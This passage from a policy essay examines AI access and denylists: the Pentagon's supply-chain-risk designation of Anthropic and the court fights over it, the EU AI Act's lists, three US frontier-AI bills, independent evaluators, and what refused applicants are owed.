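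After a disagreement with Anthropic about a denylist of uses, the Pentagon put the company on a denylist of suppliers rather than simply buying another model. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days. The exclusion also covers contractors' work on the department's systems.

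Ferren observed in June that the Pentagon was still using Claude while it struggled to find a replacement. That is awkward for a department claiming an urgent danger, although removing software from working systems takes time.

Two courts have since reached different results. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech (the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, November 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's determination by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk covered by a 2018 procurement law, and accepted the government's argument that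 Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

That reasoning could apply to almost any AI company, since a developer that trains and updates a model can usually influence it. If that ability alone is enough, the government could designate any supplier that refuses its terms. Anthropic made a similar complaint on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. Anthropic warned that other American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

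By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the designation still stood. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could insist on "any lawful use" in new contracts. The courts are deciding how the government may treat a supplier that refuses, but only Congress could add autonomous weapons to the list of uses the law forbids.

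### Lists in the EU AI Act

The European Union has put its lists into law. Article 5 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans eight practices. They include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and, with narrow exceptions, inferring employees' emotions at work. A separate list, Annex III, covers eight areas and names high-risk uses such as marking exams, sorting job applications and assessing asylum claims. These uses remain legal, but companies that supply the systems must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

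Both are denylists, in that an unlisted use is mostly free of these duties, but the EU can change one more easily than the other.

| | Prohibited practices | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the list | The European Parliament and the member states' governments, through new legislation | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object within three months, or six if they ask for longer |
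| Test for adding an entry | Whatever lawmakers agree on | The use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as uses already listed |
| Test for removing an entry | Whatever lawmakers agree on | The use no longer poses a significant risk, and removal would not reduce overall protection |
| Regular review | The Commission considers changes once a year | The same |

Sensibly, banning a use outright takes a new law, while officials can update the list of high-risk uses, which are allowed with safeguards. A supplier can also argue that its product doesn't belong on that list because, for instance, it performs only a narrow clerical task. The supplier has to document its reasons and register the product, and it can't use this exception if the product profiles people.

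Neither list includes help with hacking or biological weapons. The Act covers those dangers through separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". By default, a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but the developer can contest the classification. If the Commission designates a model on other grounds, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission publishes the list of these models.

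RUSI contrasts the American order, whose threshold is classified, with the EU AI Act, which publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models in Articles 91 and 92. Even so, RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

The Act also shows how slowly legislatures work. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft that barely covered them. The Act would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute either, because it exempts military and national security uses, where a government is least willing to accept anyone else's list.

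### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals for regulating the most advanced models that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

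| Proposal | Who tests models | Standard | What happens to a new model by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards | The developer can release it unless the government blocks it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Conditions for a government licence | The developer can't release it without approval |
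| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards set by the government | The developer can release it if it meets the standards and the commerce secretary does not block it |

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create an allowlist of models. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites the launch of GPT-5.6 as evidence that officials approve releases in practice. The model had a limited release in June, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch. A licensing law would at least let developers read the conditions for approval.

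The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, leaves more to the companies. In the July version, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license the independent verifiers and set minimum requirements for developers' own safety frameworks. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, with public comment. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the bill created this official in a single line of its definitions. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the objection matters for all three proposals, because a regulator without enough staff will either approve models it doesn't understand or keep developers waiting.

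The SAFE AI Act gives the government the most power. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Rep. Sara Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The act is the only one of the three with a formal Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

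Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the safety standards might arrive in mid-2028. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months of 2026. The emergency powers would fill the gap, but they would also give the executive the most discretion while there were the fewest rules to limit it.

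The sponsors have said much less about appeals than about blocking models. Jacobs's office promises "strong government oversight and due process" but doesn't describe a procedure. Even without one, a developer could probably sue, since the Administrative Procedure Act generally lets people harmed by a federal agency's final decision challenge it in court, though the model may be out of date before a judge rules. Developers would still have more recourse than in June, when Commerce used an export law that exempts most decisions from this kind of review.

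A customer would have less to appeal, because the bills mainly govern which models a company may release. A water utility that nobody put on a list of early users may never receive a decision it could challenge. To help the utility, Congress would also have to regulate how companies and officials choose those users.

If the current Congress doesn't pass the three proposals before it ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to introduce them again in the next one.

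### Independent experts

An independent body could judge models without a commercial interest in selling them or a political motive to punish a company that had offended the president. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings and technical staff and don't depend on AI companies for money. Under this proposal, the centres would check the government's standards for assessing models, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners.

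Under this plan, the security agencies would still make the final decision. The research centres could tell officials that a test was badly designed, but couldn't overrule them. Biosecurity advisers have long been in this position. They recommended wider reviews of pathogen research in early 2023, and the government didn't issue a new policy until May 2024. The centres would also be less independent than they look, because the Pentagon would designate them. They would have no financial stake in Anthropic's success, but they would rely on a department that was fighting Anthropic in court.

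Evaluators paid by developers have the opposite problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the evidence for a model's safety still comes from the developer or from a firm the developer chose. The federation wants a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Demand for such firms may soon grow, since a White House group called the SI Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

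Outside experts can't do much without access to the models. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but, as RUSI notes, doesn't define the term. A statute could give evaluators a right to test a model, require the regulator to answer their findings in public, and protect their funding from both the government and developers. Combining a legislature's authority with independent testing seems better than relying on either alone. The executive would still need an emergency power, because neither a parliament nor a panel of scientists can respond to an attack overnight, but that power should expire unless the regulator renews it and gives reasons.

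### What a refused applicant can demand

People who disagree about who should write a list can still agree on what the list's author owes to those refused access. De Mooy accepts that governments may review dangerous models before release, but she objects that officials exercise discretion without a procedure. Most of her proposals would apply equally well to a company that writes a list.

She first calls for published criteria, so that developers can predict, before they finish training a model, whether the government will want to review it, and companies that want early access can read the requirements. The White House has kept its criteria private. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that it mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its private preview, so the secrecy also affects competition.

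De Mooy also wants the decision-maker to give written reasons that explain the evidence and the standard, with narrow redactions for national security. Anthropic received no reasons in the June export letter. In the Pentagon case it received the notice a day after the decision, too late to correct a mistake before the decision was made. Officials can fairly reply that an emergency may not leave time for a hearing, but they could then act first and hold one within days.

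The June order allows the government "up to 30 days" with a covered model, but De Mooy says the GPT-5.6 launch left it unclear when the clock starts, what justifies an extension and what happens if officials haven't finished. She wants the developer to be free to release the model when the time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing, but a dangerous model could also be released because an agency was short of staff. For the few models that pose the gravest risks, a short extension with written reasons seems safer than automatic release.

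An appeal should go to someone other than the original decision-maker. The committee that puts a company on the Entity List also decides whether to remove it, and OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed identity check. An applicant has little hope of correcting an error under either arrangement.

Lists also need periodic review and a process for removal. The EU and the Entity List committee both review their lists every year. A refused company should know what it would have to change. Commerce lifted its June order after Anthropic made several commitments, but it had not said in the letter imposing the order what would be enough.

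### What publication would tell an evader

Some of these safeguards, most clearly an exact threshold, would help people trying to get past the list. Nvidia designed chips to fit just below the published limits, and De Mooy acknowledges that a developer could do the same with a limit on training calculations, or could make a model more dangerous after training with very little extra computing. She proposes using the public threshold only to decide which models need a closer look. The tests that follow can stay classified, and officials can revise the threshold as methods improve. Export rules have for decades combined public limits on encryption and computer performance with private methods of assessment.

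Criteria for users are safer to publish if they are hard to fake. A foreign intelligence service that learns it needs a professional-looking website can quickly make one, but it gains much less from learning that it must run a regional power grid. The Federation of American Scientists proposes "function-based" criteria of this kind, which would describe the work a trusted partner does. They suit utilities and hospitals better than lone researchers, whose work is easier to fake.

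Detailed reasons for refusal could also teach an impostor what to fix. If OpenAI told an applicant which database had exposed a forged passport, the applicant could forge a better one. OpenAI could instead say that it couldn't confirm the person's identity and let a separate reviewer examine the details. An honest applicant would then know what evidence to bring. Unlimited appeals carry a similar risk, because an attacker could use each attempt to learn more about the checks. The EU's rule for designated models, which requires new reasons and a six-month wait, would limit this, but six months is too long for a freelancer whose passport scan was blurred.

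Time limits and annual reviews give almost no help to someone trying to evade the controls. The same is true of statistics on how many applicants an operator approved or refused, provided the groups are large enough to hide individual cases. The names of approved organisations, such as Glasswing's partners, are more sensitive, but De Mooy's main demands don't require publishing them.

Saltzer and Schroeder faced the same argument about computer security in 1975. Under their principle of "open design", protection should depend on attackers lacking specific secrets, such as passwords, and not on their ignorance of how the system works. For an AI access list, the secrets are the test questions, the fraud signals and perhaps the names. An operator can keep all of these secret and still tell a rural hospital how to apply.
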